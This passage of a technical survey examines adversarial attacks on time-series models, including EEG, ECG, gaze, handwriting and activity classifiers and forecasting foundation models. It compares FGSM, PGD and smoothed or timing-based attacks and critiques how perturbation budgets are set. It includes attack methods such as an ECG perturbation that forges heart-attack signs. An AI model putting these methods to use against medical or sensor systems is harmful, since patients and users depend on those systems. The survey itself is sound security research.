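| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% |

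A fooling rate also counts wrong predictions that become right, so it differs slightly from a drop in accuracy. Even so, the iterative attack was clearly stronger in eight of the nine cases. The choice of attack also changes which network appears most robust. On GunPoint and Strawberry, ResCNN was the most robust of the three networks under FGSM but the least robust under the iterative attack.

The exception is the LSTM on PowerCons, where ten steps did worse than one. The network was still vulnerable, since the iterative version of *GENADA*, which chooses each step with a trained generator instead of the gradient, changed 67.4% of its predictions. Following the gradient probably worked poorly on this network, so the 11.3% reflects a failed attack rather than a robust network.

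Comparing a one-step attack with a multi-step attack is fair only if both can change the signal by the same maximum amount. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), which covers 128 UCR datasets, FGSM changes each value by 0.1 in one step, while PGD changes it by 0.0005 per step. The paper uses 40 PGD steps to generate training examples, which change each value by at most 0.02 in total. If PGD was less effective than FGSM under these settings, the reason could be that it could change each value only a fifth as much.

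### Resistant datasets and models

The same attack can succeed at very different rates on different data. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), PGD succeeded on about 95% of heart recordings and 85% of series in the LowVar dataset, but on only about 50% of series in the SeqComb-UV dataset. A different attack, BlackTreeS, reached 52% on SeqComb-UV, so the lower rate there does not seem to be specific to PGD.

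Vulnerability also depends on the model. Kroll's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (2025), tested three self-supervised models on 128 UCR datasets. These models learn to summarise series without labels, and a classifier then works from the summaries. The attacks could change each value by at most 0.1 (an L-infinity limit of 0.1), as in the experiment by Fawaz and colleagues. TS2Vec lost at most 8% of its accuracy across five attacks, while Series2Vec was much more vulnerable.

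If the TS2Vec result holds up, it is an exception to the first image finding, since the network had no defence. But image researchers have often seen apparent robustness disappear under a better attack. Kroll included one attack that needs no gradient, which makes a misleading gradient a less likely explanation. However, that attack had to find a single perturbation that works on every input, which is much harder than fitting a perturbation to each one. An attack designed for TS2Vec would be a better test.

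### Brain recordings

An EEG records voltages from the brain, usually through electrodes on the scalp. In a brain-computer interface, a classifier turns these voltages into commands. For example, a user may steer a wheelchair by imagining movements of the left or right hand. Wu and colleagues point out in their review of physiological signals that EEG spelling systems may be the only way some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis can express opinions without using their muscles.

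Xiao Zhang and Dongrui Wu brought FGSM to EEG classifiers in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019). Ordinary FGSM needs the correct label, but an attacker usually cannot know what movement a user is imagining, so Zhang and Wu used the classifier's predicted label instead. When the classifier is right, the two labels match and the attack is unchanged. When it is wrong, the attack pushes the input away from a wrong label and may even correct the prediction. The substitution therefore weakens the attack only slightly against an accurate classifier, but more against a poor one. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) describes the attack as effective and transferable.

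SAGA, an attack on EEG classifiers by Feng and colleagues, combines PGD with a mask so that it alters only some electrodes and moments. Changing 5% of the data lowered accuracy by 77.02% on average. Image attacks under an L-infinity budget usually change nearly every pixel, but for EEG, changing a small share of well-chosen values can apparently be enough.

Chowdhury and Hossain compared four convolutional networks under FGSM attacks on two datasets. One dataset contains recordings from nine people who imagined moving the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. They measured the perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm, and the table gives accuracy.

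| Network | Before attack | After attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SleepEEGNet | 24.91% | 1.36% | 44.66% | 25.95% | 24.02% |
| EEGNet | 42.35% | 5.27% | 50.76% | 34.43% | 31.38% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.66% | 6.17% | 99.44% | 95.18% | 90.51% |
| Their own network | 88.21% | 73.02% | 100.00% | 99.99% | 99.94% |

In the first two columns, the accuracy of three networks falls below 7%, which resembles the image results. But SleepEEGNet was no better than random guessing among four classes even before the attack, and Chowdhury and Hossain do not give the attack budget for the "after attack" column. The other columns conflict with that one, since they show a perturbation of 0.1 raising DeepConvNet's accuracy from 47.66% to 99.44%.

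Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that their own network's results may appear unusually strong, and they credit the input format, consistent training settings and averaging over several networks. None of these explains why an attack would make a classifier more accurate. A likelier cause is leakage of the correct label. FGSM uses that label to compute each perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The paper shows results for a "robust model", which suggests that some of the networks were trained on such examples.

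The experiment is also close to an image attack. Chowdhury and Hossain converted each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, and scaled its pixels to between 0 and 1. They then used FGSM to change the pixels, so the altered picture may not correspond to any possible voltage recording. They describe PGD but report no results for it, so the experiment does not show whether iterative attacks beat one-step attacks on EEG.

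### Movement sensors

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 127 papers, highlights a result in which FGSM lowers the accuracy of activity recognition from 95.1% to 3.4%. The figures come from *Adar* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2019), whose abstract attributes the drop to "simple evasion attacks" without naming FGSM or giving the maximum perturbation size.

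According to Sah's online summary of *Adar*, thirty people performed six activities while an accelerometer and a gyroscope recorded their movement 50 times a second. Software cut the recordings into 2.56-second windows and computed 561 features from each. One network took these features as input, while a convolutional network took the sensor signal itself.

| Input | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
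| --- | --- | --- |
| 561 features | 95.1% | 3.4% |
| Sensor signal | 93.1% | 16.8% |

The famous figure therefore comes from the network that takes features as input. As with the 54 gaze features, the altered values may not match any possible movement. The fall in accuracy from 93.1% to 16.8% is the better evidence on sensor signals, and it is still severe, since random guessing among six activities would give 16.7%.

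On the sensor signal, the iterative attack lowered accuracy more than one-step attacks with the same budget, as it does on images. When the attacks on the feature network aimed to have every activity classified as sitting, the one-step attack moved more samples out of their correct class, but the iterative attack got more samples classified as sitting. Reaching a chosen class takes more precision than causing any mistake, which a single large step can easily do. Sah also found that the one-step targeted attack on the sensor signal became less successful at large budgets, because so much added noise destroyed the signal.

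Wi-Fi signals can reveal activity too, because a moving body disturbs them. *SecureSense* (2022) reports that FGSM with a maximum perturbation of 0.1 lowered the accuracy of an undefended Wi-Fi activity classifier from 96.6% to 35.6%.

### Forecasts have no class to flip

A forecasting model predicts the next values of a series. Because it outputs numbers rather than a class, an attack cannot turn a correct answer into an incorrect one as it can with a classifier. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much an attack increases the forecasting error. They attacked six foundation models, which are large models trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The eight datasets included road traffic, weather, solar power and daily births in the United States.

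The error of a forecast is the sum of its absolute mistakes divided by the sum of the absolute true values. Zhang and colleagues then compute the relative error deviation:

$$\mathrm{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose the true values are 10, 12 and 14, and a model forecasts 11, 12 and 13. The mistakes add up to 2 and the true values to 36, so the error is 2/36, or 0.056. If an attack changes the forecast to 13, 15 and 17, the mistakes add up to 9 and the error is 0.25. RED is then 3.5, meaning the error grew by 3.5 times its original size. A RED of 0 means the attack did not change the error.

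The attacker cannot use the true future values because they do not exist yet, so PGD pushes the forecast as far as possible from the model's original forecast. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 steps of PGD on the four models with usable gradients. They also used SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. The table gives the lowest and highest RED over the eight datasets, averaged over several budgets.

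| Model | PGD | SimBA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | n/a | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | n/a | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Of the six forecasting models, TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable. The PGD attack multiplied its error on solar power data by about 50, even though it had the lowest error on unaltered data. Forecasting models can therefore fail as badly as image classifiers. The other models' vulnerability varied a lot, and the SimBA attack barely affected UniTS.

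The low PGD figures for TimeMoE understate its vulnerability. SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets, although it had no access to the model's internals. TimeMoE sends each input through only some parts of the network, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the gradient PGD uses. SimBA also increased the errors of Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort input values into bins and so block ordinary gradient attacks altogether, much as the fixation rule does for gaze.

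RED can exaggerate the harm when a model is already very accurate. TimeMoE has an error of only 0.04 on daily births, so a RED of 1.60 under SimBA raises the error to about 0.10, and the forecast is still fairly good. On solar power, a slightly lower RED of 1.43 raises the error from 0.41 to about 1.0, so the errors are about as large as the values themselves.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false forecast, such as the original turned upside down, and tries to make the model produce it. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign of RED for these attacks, so that 1 means the forecast matched the target exactly. For the upside-down target, PGD scored 0.58 on TimesFM and 0.23 on TimeMoE. Attacks that tried to shift only part of a forecast were less successful. When the target changed only the last quarter, PGD scored 0.29 on TimesFM but −6.16 on UniTS. An unaltered input would have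 scored zero, so the attack on UniTS moved the forecast away from its target.

Longer inputs again helped the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 past values and let PGD change half of them, the error under attack grew more than sevenfold. The most vulnerable values were usually the latest ones, just before the forecast.

### The same budget on different scales

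These drops do not show that, say, movement classifiers are more fragile than Wi-Fi classifiers. The researchers scaled their data differently, so the attack budgets are not comparable.

Suppose an accelerometer measures from −2 g to +2 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and its readings have a standard deviation of 0.25 g while a person walks. If researchers scale the full range to between 0 and 1, a perturbation budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change each reading by up to 0.4 g, which is more than the standard deviation. If they instead divide the readings by their standard deviation, the same budget allows changes of up to 0.025 g, one-sixteenth as large.

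The studies above use several different scales:

| Study | Input | Budget | Unit of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustBench | CIFAR-10 images | 0.031 (8/255) | full brightness range |
| Fawaz and colleagues | UCR series | 0.1 | standard deviation |
| Chowdhury and Hossain | EEG spectrograms | 0.1 to 0.5 | full pixel range |
| Zhang and colleagues | series to forecast | 0.25 to 1 | variance of the input |

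The last scale, variance, is an odd choice because it is in squared units. A series in kilowatts with a standard deviation of 2 has a variance of 4, so a budget of 0.25 allows a change of 1 kilowatt, or half a standard deviation. In watts, the same series has a standard deviation of 2,000 and a variance of 4,000,000, so the same budget allows a change of 1,000,000 watts, or 500 standard deviations. The rule only makes sense if Zhang and colleagues rescaled the series first, and the small errors of some models under attack suggest that they did. Even then, their largest budget allows each value to move by a full standard deviation.

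Studies also differ in the norm they use. Kroll notes that other work on time series used budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, and that some papers report the drop in accuracy while others report the attack's success rate. Kroll concludes that these differences make it hard to compare models from different papers.

Converting budgets to standard deviations allows a rough comparison with images. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Fawaz and colleagues used a slightly smaller budget, a tenth of a standard deviation. The undefended image network on RobustBench loses all of its accuracy under AutoAttack, while their ResNet lost 56.89% on average under BIM. This gap does not necessarily mean that time series are safer, since AutoAttack is stronger than BIM and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to change, compared with 24 in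 the shortest UCR series.

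## Does a small change mean the same for a signal as for a picture?

An Lp budget is meant to allow only input changes that leave the correct answer the same. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* includes this assumption in its definition of adversarial attacks as small perturbations "that do not change the semantic content" but cause large errors. Anyone can check the assumption for photographs. If people still see a dog in the altered picture, a network that labels it "cat" is wrong.

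Checking whether an altered input still deserves its label is much harder with signals, because few people can read them by eye. Most people could not tell from a plot of wrist acceleration whether an altered recording still shows walking. The label also often comes from outside the signal. A gaze recording is labeled "comic" because the person was reading a comic, and editing the file cannot change that. But an edit can make the recording fit newspaper reading better than comic reading, and an Lp budget does not measure this.

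Changes can also be easier to see in a plot than in a picture. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ECGadv*, changed a few values by 0.1 in an array ranging from −1 to 1, then drew the original and changed versions as lines and as grey-scale images. The difference stood out more in the lines. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, changed one value in a photograph and one in a heart recording by 37.72%. The change was hard to notice in the photograph and obvious in the recording, but the comparison is uneven because the photograph has tens of thousands of pixels and the recording only 96 values. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) reports that standard attacks leave noticeable artefacts in time series, and calls for a constraint broader than L2 or L-infinity.

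A viewer can notice a change that doesn't alter the signal's meaning. For example, a heart recording can look obviously tampered with and still lead to the same diagnosis.

### Recordings of different classes can be close together

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) make the most detailed case against Lp budgets in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*. They argue that Lp distance misjudges how similar two time series are, so an attack can stay within its budget and still produce a signal that belongs to another class. In a dataset of chlorine concentrations, they found recordings from different classes separated by an L2 distance of 0.3 or less, about the size of the average FGSM perturbation in their experiments.

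*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports the same problem in WISDM, a set of phone accelerometer recordings of six activities. Some recordings of different activities were at most 2 apart, while FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded on more than 70% of recordings only when the allowed change was at least 2.

No classifier can be fully robust if the perturbation budget is at least half the distance between two recordings with different labels. If the recordings are 2 apart, for example, the point halfway between them is within 1 of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so with a budget of 1 or more it fails on at least one of the recordings. Adversarial training at that budget can also give the network contradictory labels for the same input.

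How much this matters depends on what share of recordings have such close neighbours, which neither paper reports for these datasets. Sitting and standing both involve little motion, so a few close pairs in WISDM would not be surprising.

Wang and colleagues provide a broader measure, which they call the camouflage coefficient. For an adversarial example $x'$ that started in class $i$ and that the classifier puts in class $j$, it is

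$$C(x') = \frac{\|x' - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x' - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average of all recordings in class $i$, and $d_i$ is their mean distance from that average. A value above 1 means the altered recording is closer to the wrong class than to its own, relative to the spread of each class. The coefficient averaged 1.08 for FGSM and 0.99 for PGD over ten UCR datasets, so a typical PGD example was about as close to the wrong class as to the right one.

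This supports the critique, but the perturbations were very large. By Wang and colleagues' measure, PGD changed the series by an average of 23% of the data's range, compared with about 3% for the usual budget on CIFAR-10. The coefficient also uses an ordinary distance, so it may misjudge similarity in the same way.

### Dynamic time warping

Belkhouja and colleagues propose replacing Euclidean distance with DTW, the distance behind one of the classifiers that Karim and colleagues attacked. Euclidean distance compares the first value of one series with the first value of the other, the second with the second, and so on. DTW may match one value with several neighbouring values in the other series, and it picks the cheapest way of matching them in order. For series $x$ and $z$, it fills in a table of costs:

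$$D(i,j) = |x_i - z_j| + \min\{D(i-1,\,j-1),\; D(i-1,\,j),\; D(i,\,j-1)\}$$

The entry $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total distance for matching the first $i$ values of $x$ with the first $j$ values of $z$. The three options in the minimum are to advance in both series, in $x$ only, or in $z$ only. The last entry in the table is the DTW distance.

The series 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 contain the same bump, one step earlier in the second. Point by point, they differ by 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so their Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. The table below gives the DTW costs, with the first series down the side and the second across the top.

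| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **0** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A path of zeros runs from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the DTW distance is 0. The path matches both opening zeros of the first series with the single opening zero of the second, and at the end it matches one value of the first series with two of the second.

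For many signals this is the right answer, since a gesture that starts a moment later is still the same gesture. But DTW also ignores differences in duration. The series 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 also have a DTW distance of 0. If they are eye positions sampled 30 times a second, the first shows a fixation of 0.17 seconds and then one of 0.10 seconds, and the second shows the reverse. A classifier that uses fixation durations should be able to distinguish them.

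### An attack with a DTW budget

Computing DTW at every step of an attack is slow, and DTW is not differentiable. Belkhouja and colleagues get around both problems by choosing a random matching path $P$ in advance and keeping it fixed. The cost along $P$ can never be lower than the DTW distance, because DTW is the minimum over all paths. Keeping the cost along $P$ within the budget therefore keeps the DTW distance within it too. The attack lowers the loss

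$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha_1 \, \mathrm{dist}_P(x, x') - \alpha_2 \, \mathrm{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x, x')$$

The first term pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong class. The second keeps the altered series close to the original along the path $P$. The third rewards a large point-by-point difference, which drives the attack towards examples that a Euclidean budget would exclude. Belkhouja and colleagues avoid paths that match a few values with very many, because such paths produced signals that no longer resembled the original.

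On five datasets, including heart recordings and racket sports movements, the white-box DTW attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen class for every input. In most cases it also fooled networks adversarially trained with PGD. Those networks had been trained to resist small Euclidean changes, and the DTW attack searches for large ones, so this result does not show that it is a stronger attack than PGD in general.

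Belkhouja and colleagues also prove that every series within a squared Euclidean distance δ of the original is within a DTW distance δ as well. They present this as an advantage because it gives an attacker more candidates. But switching to DTW at the same budget then removes none of the candidates that belong to another class. If a Euclidean budget on WISDM is large enough to reach a different activity, the equivalent DTW budget is too.

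DTW therefore helps only if a much smaller budget can cover the harmless changes. That is plausible for some data. In one dataset that Belkhouja and colleagues plotted, the classes formed clearer clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

### Limits on summary statistics

The attack of Belkhouja and Doppa, TSA-STAT, limits how far the altered series may differ from the original in its mean, its standard deviation, its root mean square, and either its skewness (how lopsided the values are) or its kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). It produces the altered series with a polynomial:

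$$x' = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$$

The coefficients can differ at every time step. The attack adjusts them until the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer, while keeping the statistics nearly unchanged. For a single recording, the polynomial's other terms add nothing, because $a_0$ alone can produce any series. They can help when one set of coefficients has to work on many recordings, because they make the change depend on the input.

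In most tests on two sets of phone movement data, including tests on PGD-trained networks, at least 70% of TSA-STAT's adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's chosen class. The attack did less well on two other datasets, and on the chlorine data it was about as effective as FGSM. Belkhouja and Doppa reason that PGD training would have stopped TSA-STAT if PGD were the stronger attack. But they trained with PGD budgets below 0.4, and TSA-STAT has no Lp budget, so its changes may simply have been larger.

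The choice of statistics is a more serious weakness, because none of them depends on the order of the values. The series 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1 have the same mean, standard deviation, root mean square, skewness and kurtosis, but only the first contains a smooth bump. Belkhouja and Doppa started with nine statistics and dropped those on which the optimisation did not converge well. Autocorrelation, the only one of the nine that depends on order, is not in the final set.

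The TSA-STAT paper's evidence that its altered series keep their meaning is a two-dimensional map of the data. On this map, TSA-STAT examples lie at least as close to their originals as PGD examples do. This is weaker evidence than the judgement of someone who can read the signals.

### Smoothing an attack on heart recordings

Heart recordings (ECGs) are one of the few signals that experts read by eye every day. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a 13-layer convolutional network that sorts short ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The network was 88% accurate on the three classes other than noise. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020.

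On ECGs, plain PGD left square-wave artefacts that no heart produces. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every sample up or down by the same amount. The perturbation is therefore flat where neighbouring samples share a gradient sign and jumps where the sign flips. This pattern looks like faint grain in a photograph but like a row of steps on an ECG.

Han and colleagues removed the steps by averaging each value of the perturbation with its neighbours. Suppose the perturbation jumps from −10 to +10 between two samples. A plain average over five samples turns the jump into −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10, so neighbouring values differ by at most 4 instead of 20. Smoothing a finished perturbation could ruin the attack, so they made it part of the optimisation:

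$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \theta * K_k$$

Each $K_k$ is a bell-shaped set of weights covering 5 to 19 samples, and $*$ denotes the weighted average around each sample. PGD then adjusts $\theta$ while the network receives only the smoothed result. The attack caused the network to misclassify 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly.

Two specialists then viewed original recordings side by side with their altered versions and picked out the altered one 95% of the time for plain PGD and 62% of the time for the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%, so smoothing hid most of the tampering but probably not all of it. In another test, they judged that an average of 246.5 of 250 smoothed examples belonged to the same class as the original.

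Han and colleagues did not ask the specialists whether the plain PGD examples had changed class, but Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same data with a different network. They attacked it once with an L2 penalty and once with a penalty on roughness, measured as the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. The L2 attack left small repeated peaks that are almost impossible in a real heartbeat, but three cardiologists still gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks and thought instrument noise might have caused the disturbances.

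| What viewers did | Plain attack | Smooth attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists spotted the altered recording (Han and colleagues) | 95% | 62% |
| Online workers judged it closer to the original (Chen and colleagues) | 19% | 81% |
| Cardiologists kept the same diagnosis (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |

The plain attack is PGD in the first row and the L2 attack in the other two. The cardiologists saw only 12 original recordings and three altered versions of each, so the last row rests on little data. Still, it suggests that the usual objection to Lp attacks on ECGs is about how visible the changes are, since they looked wrong but did not turn one diagnosis into another.

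Researchers have since tried other ways of making perturbations look natural, and they disagree about what looks natural. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) confines its perturbations to high frequencies, nearly the opposite of smoothing, on the grounds that fast oscillations are harder to notice than square waves. To train better classifiers from little data, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, convert the ECG into a learned summary, perturb the summary, and convert it back into a recording. On patients with pacemakers, this approach scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 when they perturbed the raw signal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

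### One perturbation for every patient

The attacks on ECGs described so far fit a perturbation to each recording. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any recording. Jia and Liao (2025) state in *SCAR* that a standard budget of 10 microvolts is too small for an effective universal perturbation on ECGs, because heartbeats differ too much between patients. They give no success rate at that budget.

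They therefore allowed changes of up to 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in others, which is 10 to 20 times as much. To keep the result plausible, they restricted the perturbation to frequencies below 15 Hz and smoothed it over 50 milliseconds at every step of the optimisation. The resulting pattern fooled the network it was made for on 82.46% of recordings. An ordinary universal perturbation with the same limits, smoothed only at the end, fooled that network on 80.27%.

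In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the network classified the signal as a heart attack, although Jia and Liao had not targeted a particular class. The perturbation had raised the ST segment, the stretch after each main spike. Doctors use the same sign to diagnose heart attacks, and the limits of 0.1 and 0.2 millivolts are about the size of the elevation they look for.

This makes it doubtful that these are adversarial examples in the usual sense. The patient is still healthy, but the altered recording shows a sign of a heart attack, and a cardiologist might read it the same way as the network. Jia and Liao call the result a forgery and intend it to fool the human reader too. It is a real threat, but we learn little from it about whether the network makes mistakes that a person would not.

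### Editing the timing of handwriting

An Lp budget can also greatly overstate how much a signal has changed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) attacked networks that recognise characters from the path of a pen. Adding noise to the pen positions makes the strokes visibly shaky, but their attack leaves most positions alone and changes the times at which the pen reaches them.

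Each step of the attack inserts one point and deletes another, so the series stays the same length. The new point goes halfway between two neighbours in the part of the stroke that matters least to the network's answer. The deleted point is the one that matters most, excluding the two ends. The steps repeat until the answer is wrong or the attack reaches a maximum number of steps.

Suppose a pen moves in a straight line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. Inserting 0.5 and deleting 6 gives 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7. The pen still draws the same line, but five of the eight values have changed by a full step. The L-infinity distance is 1 and the Euclidean distance is about 2.3. On a curved stroke, deleting a point cuts a corner, which changes the shape slightly.

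The table gives recognition accuracy under white-box attacks. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the PGD budget was 0.1 for digits and letters and 0.03 for Chinese characters.

| Characters | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Timing edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 98.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 25.5% |
| Capital letters | 98.1% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Small letters | 97.1% | 30.4% | 6.0% | 18.4% |
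| Chinese characters | 95.0% | 53.8% | 0.7% | 29.2% |

Timing edits were weaker than the Carlini-Wagner attack throughout, but they beat PGD on small letters and Chinese characters. For some characters, one insertion and one deletion were enough to change the predicted class. A network can therefore fail on a change that a reader would barely see but that exceeds a typical Lp limit.

Tamura and colleagues measured similarity by drawing the characters as images and comparing the images by computer. They leave a test with human readers to future work. The images contain no timing, so the comparison misses most of what the attack changed. Ignoring timing is reasonable for reading a character, but it would not be for verifying a signature, where the rhythm of the pen may help identify the writer.

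### Budgets based on sensor noise

There is a good argument for keeping Lp budgets if the sensor's maximum error sets their size. Two recordings that differ by less than this error at every sample could come from the same event. A classifier that labels them differently is relying on differences that the sensor cannot measure. This is a failure whether or not a person could notice the change or read the signal.

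This also answers part of the critique by Belkhouja and colleagues. The budget of 2 on WISDM was the amount PGD needed to succeed, and was not based on the accelerometer's accuracy. If recordings of two activities were within sensor error of each other, no classifier could reliably separate them with that sensor, and a different distance measure would not help.

Training within an Lp budget can also protect against other kinds of change. In Jia and Liao's experiments, a network trained with PGD withstood SCAR on 90.2% of recordings, but training on SCAR examples gave little protection against PGD, which the network withstood on 2.98%. But a network that withstands SCAR by ignoring a raised ST segment might also miss real heart attacks.

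Attack results under a noise-based budget are a poor guide to how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because FGSM sets the direction of every change. For a series of 24 values, independent random noise would match all 24 directions about once in 17 million recordings. Measuring failures in ordinary use requires a separate test with realistic noise. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* reports that electrode movement and motion artefacts lowered a network's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.1 or 0.2, depending on how the software had turned the ECG into an image.

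Real noise also has a structure that an Lp budget doesn't capture. A loose electrode makes the whole trace drift slowly, while PGD can produce square waves that stay within the same limits but don't resemble any sensor fault. A better budget would restrict a perturbation's shape as well as its size.

### Position and timing in gaze

Some clinicians use eye-movement traces to diagnose balance disorders, but hardly anyone has practice in telling from a trace whether a person was reading a comic or a newspaper. A test with human viewers would therefore be of little use for the classifier that Hagestedt and colleagues attacked. Sensor noise is a more practical basis for setting a perturbation budget.

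Tracker error is the obvious starting point for setting a perturbation budget. Suppose the positions from 0 to 1 in the data span a field of view of 100 degrees, and the tracker is accurate to one degree, or 0.01. Erasing a fixation in the earlier example required moving a sample by 0.11, which is 11 times the error. A budget based on tracker error would rule that out, but it would still allow attacks on fixations that barely fit the rule. If the middle sample is already 0.095 from its neighbours, moving it another 0.01 away exceeds the limit of 0.10 and erases the fixation.

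The type of error matters too. Poor calibration can shift every position by one degree in the same direction, which leaves every fixation and saccade intact. Independent errors of one degree at each sample have the same L-infinity size but make a steady gaze look jittery. Chen and colleagues' roughness measure distinguishes the two because it is zero for a constant shift.

During a fixation, the eye also drifts, trembles and makes tiny saccades, usually of less than a degree. Changes of this size should not matter for recognising what someone is reading, and the fixation rule is designed to ignore them. But they may help identify a person, so a perturbation within a budget that is harmless for the first task could remove information that the second relies on.

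Changes in timing need a separate limit. At 30 samples a second, a saccade that starts just before a sample rather than just after it can appear 33 milliseconds early. If the saccade crosses 0.3 of the field of view, this shift changes one value by 0.3, which is 30 times the assumed tracker error. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 excludes the shift, even though the eye movement is almost identical. A limit based on dynamic time warping (DTW) would allow it, but would also allow a change that doubles the length of a fixation.

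A perturbation budget for gaze could limit changes in position and timing separately. For example, it could let each sample move by up to the tracker's error and each saccade shift in time by up to one sampling interval, though the exact values would depend on the tracker and the task. This would allow the small delays that an Lp budget rules out, while keeping fixation durations close to what the tracker recorded.

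## Do adversarial examples pass between sensor models as they do between image models?

Most of the attacks described so far are white-box, but a company that sells a speech recogniser or an activity tracker usually keeps the trained model private. An outsider can still make adversarial examples by attacking a substitute model (the surrogate), then try them on the private model (the target). *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image models, examines the strictest version, in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while making the examples. Avoiding queries helps the attacker because too many can alert the defender and most commercial services charge for them, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020).

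If adversarial examples don't transfer between sensor models, the white-box results above matter much less for any system whose internals are secret.

### Why an example made for one model can fool another

*GENADA* gives the usual explanation for transfer, which is that models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions. The three-feature classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM, with score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.4, can serve as a surrogate. Suppose the target model's score is t = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.25. Both classifiers put the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) in class A, with scores of s = 0.3 and t = 0.2.

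With a budget of 0.1, FGSM on the surrogate gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), which the surrogate classifies as B. The target's score falls only to 0.05, so its output is still A. The two models' weights have the same signs on the first two features but opposite signs on the third, so lowering the third feature raised the target's score. An attack using the target's own gradient would have succeeded, with a score of −0.05. The transferred attack also succeeds if the budget rises to 0.14, which lowers the target's score to −0.01. Transfer therefore needs either similar gradients or a perturbation that goes well past the surrogate's boundary.

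### Speech recognition: no transfer in 257,211 attempts

The clearest report of a finding about image classifiers that did not carry over comes from speech recognition. The speech recognisers that researchers usually attacked around 2020 split the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and compute a few features from each. A network assigns a character to every frame, and a decoder merges the characters into words.

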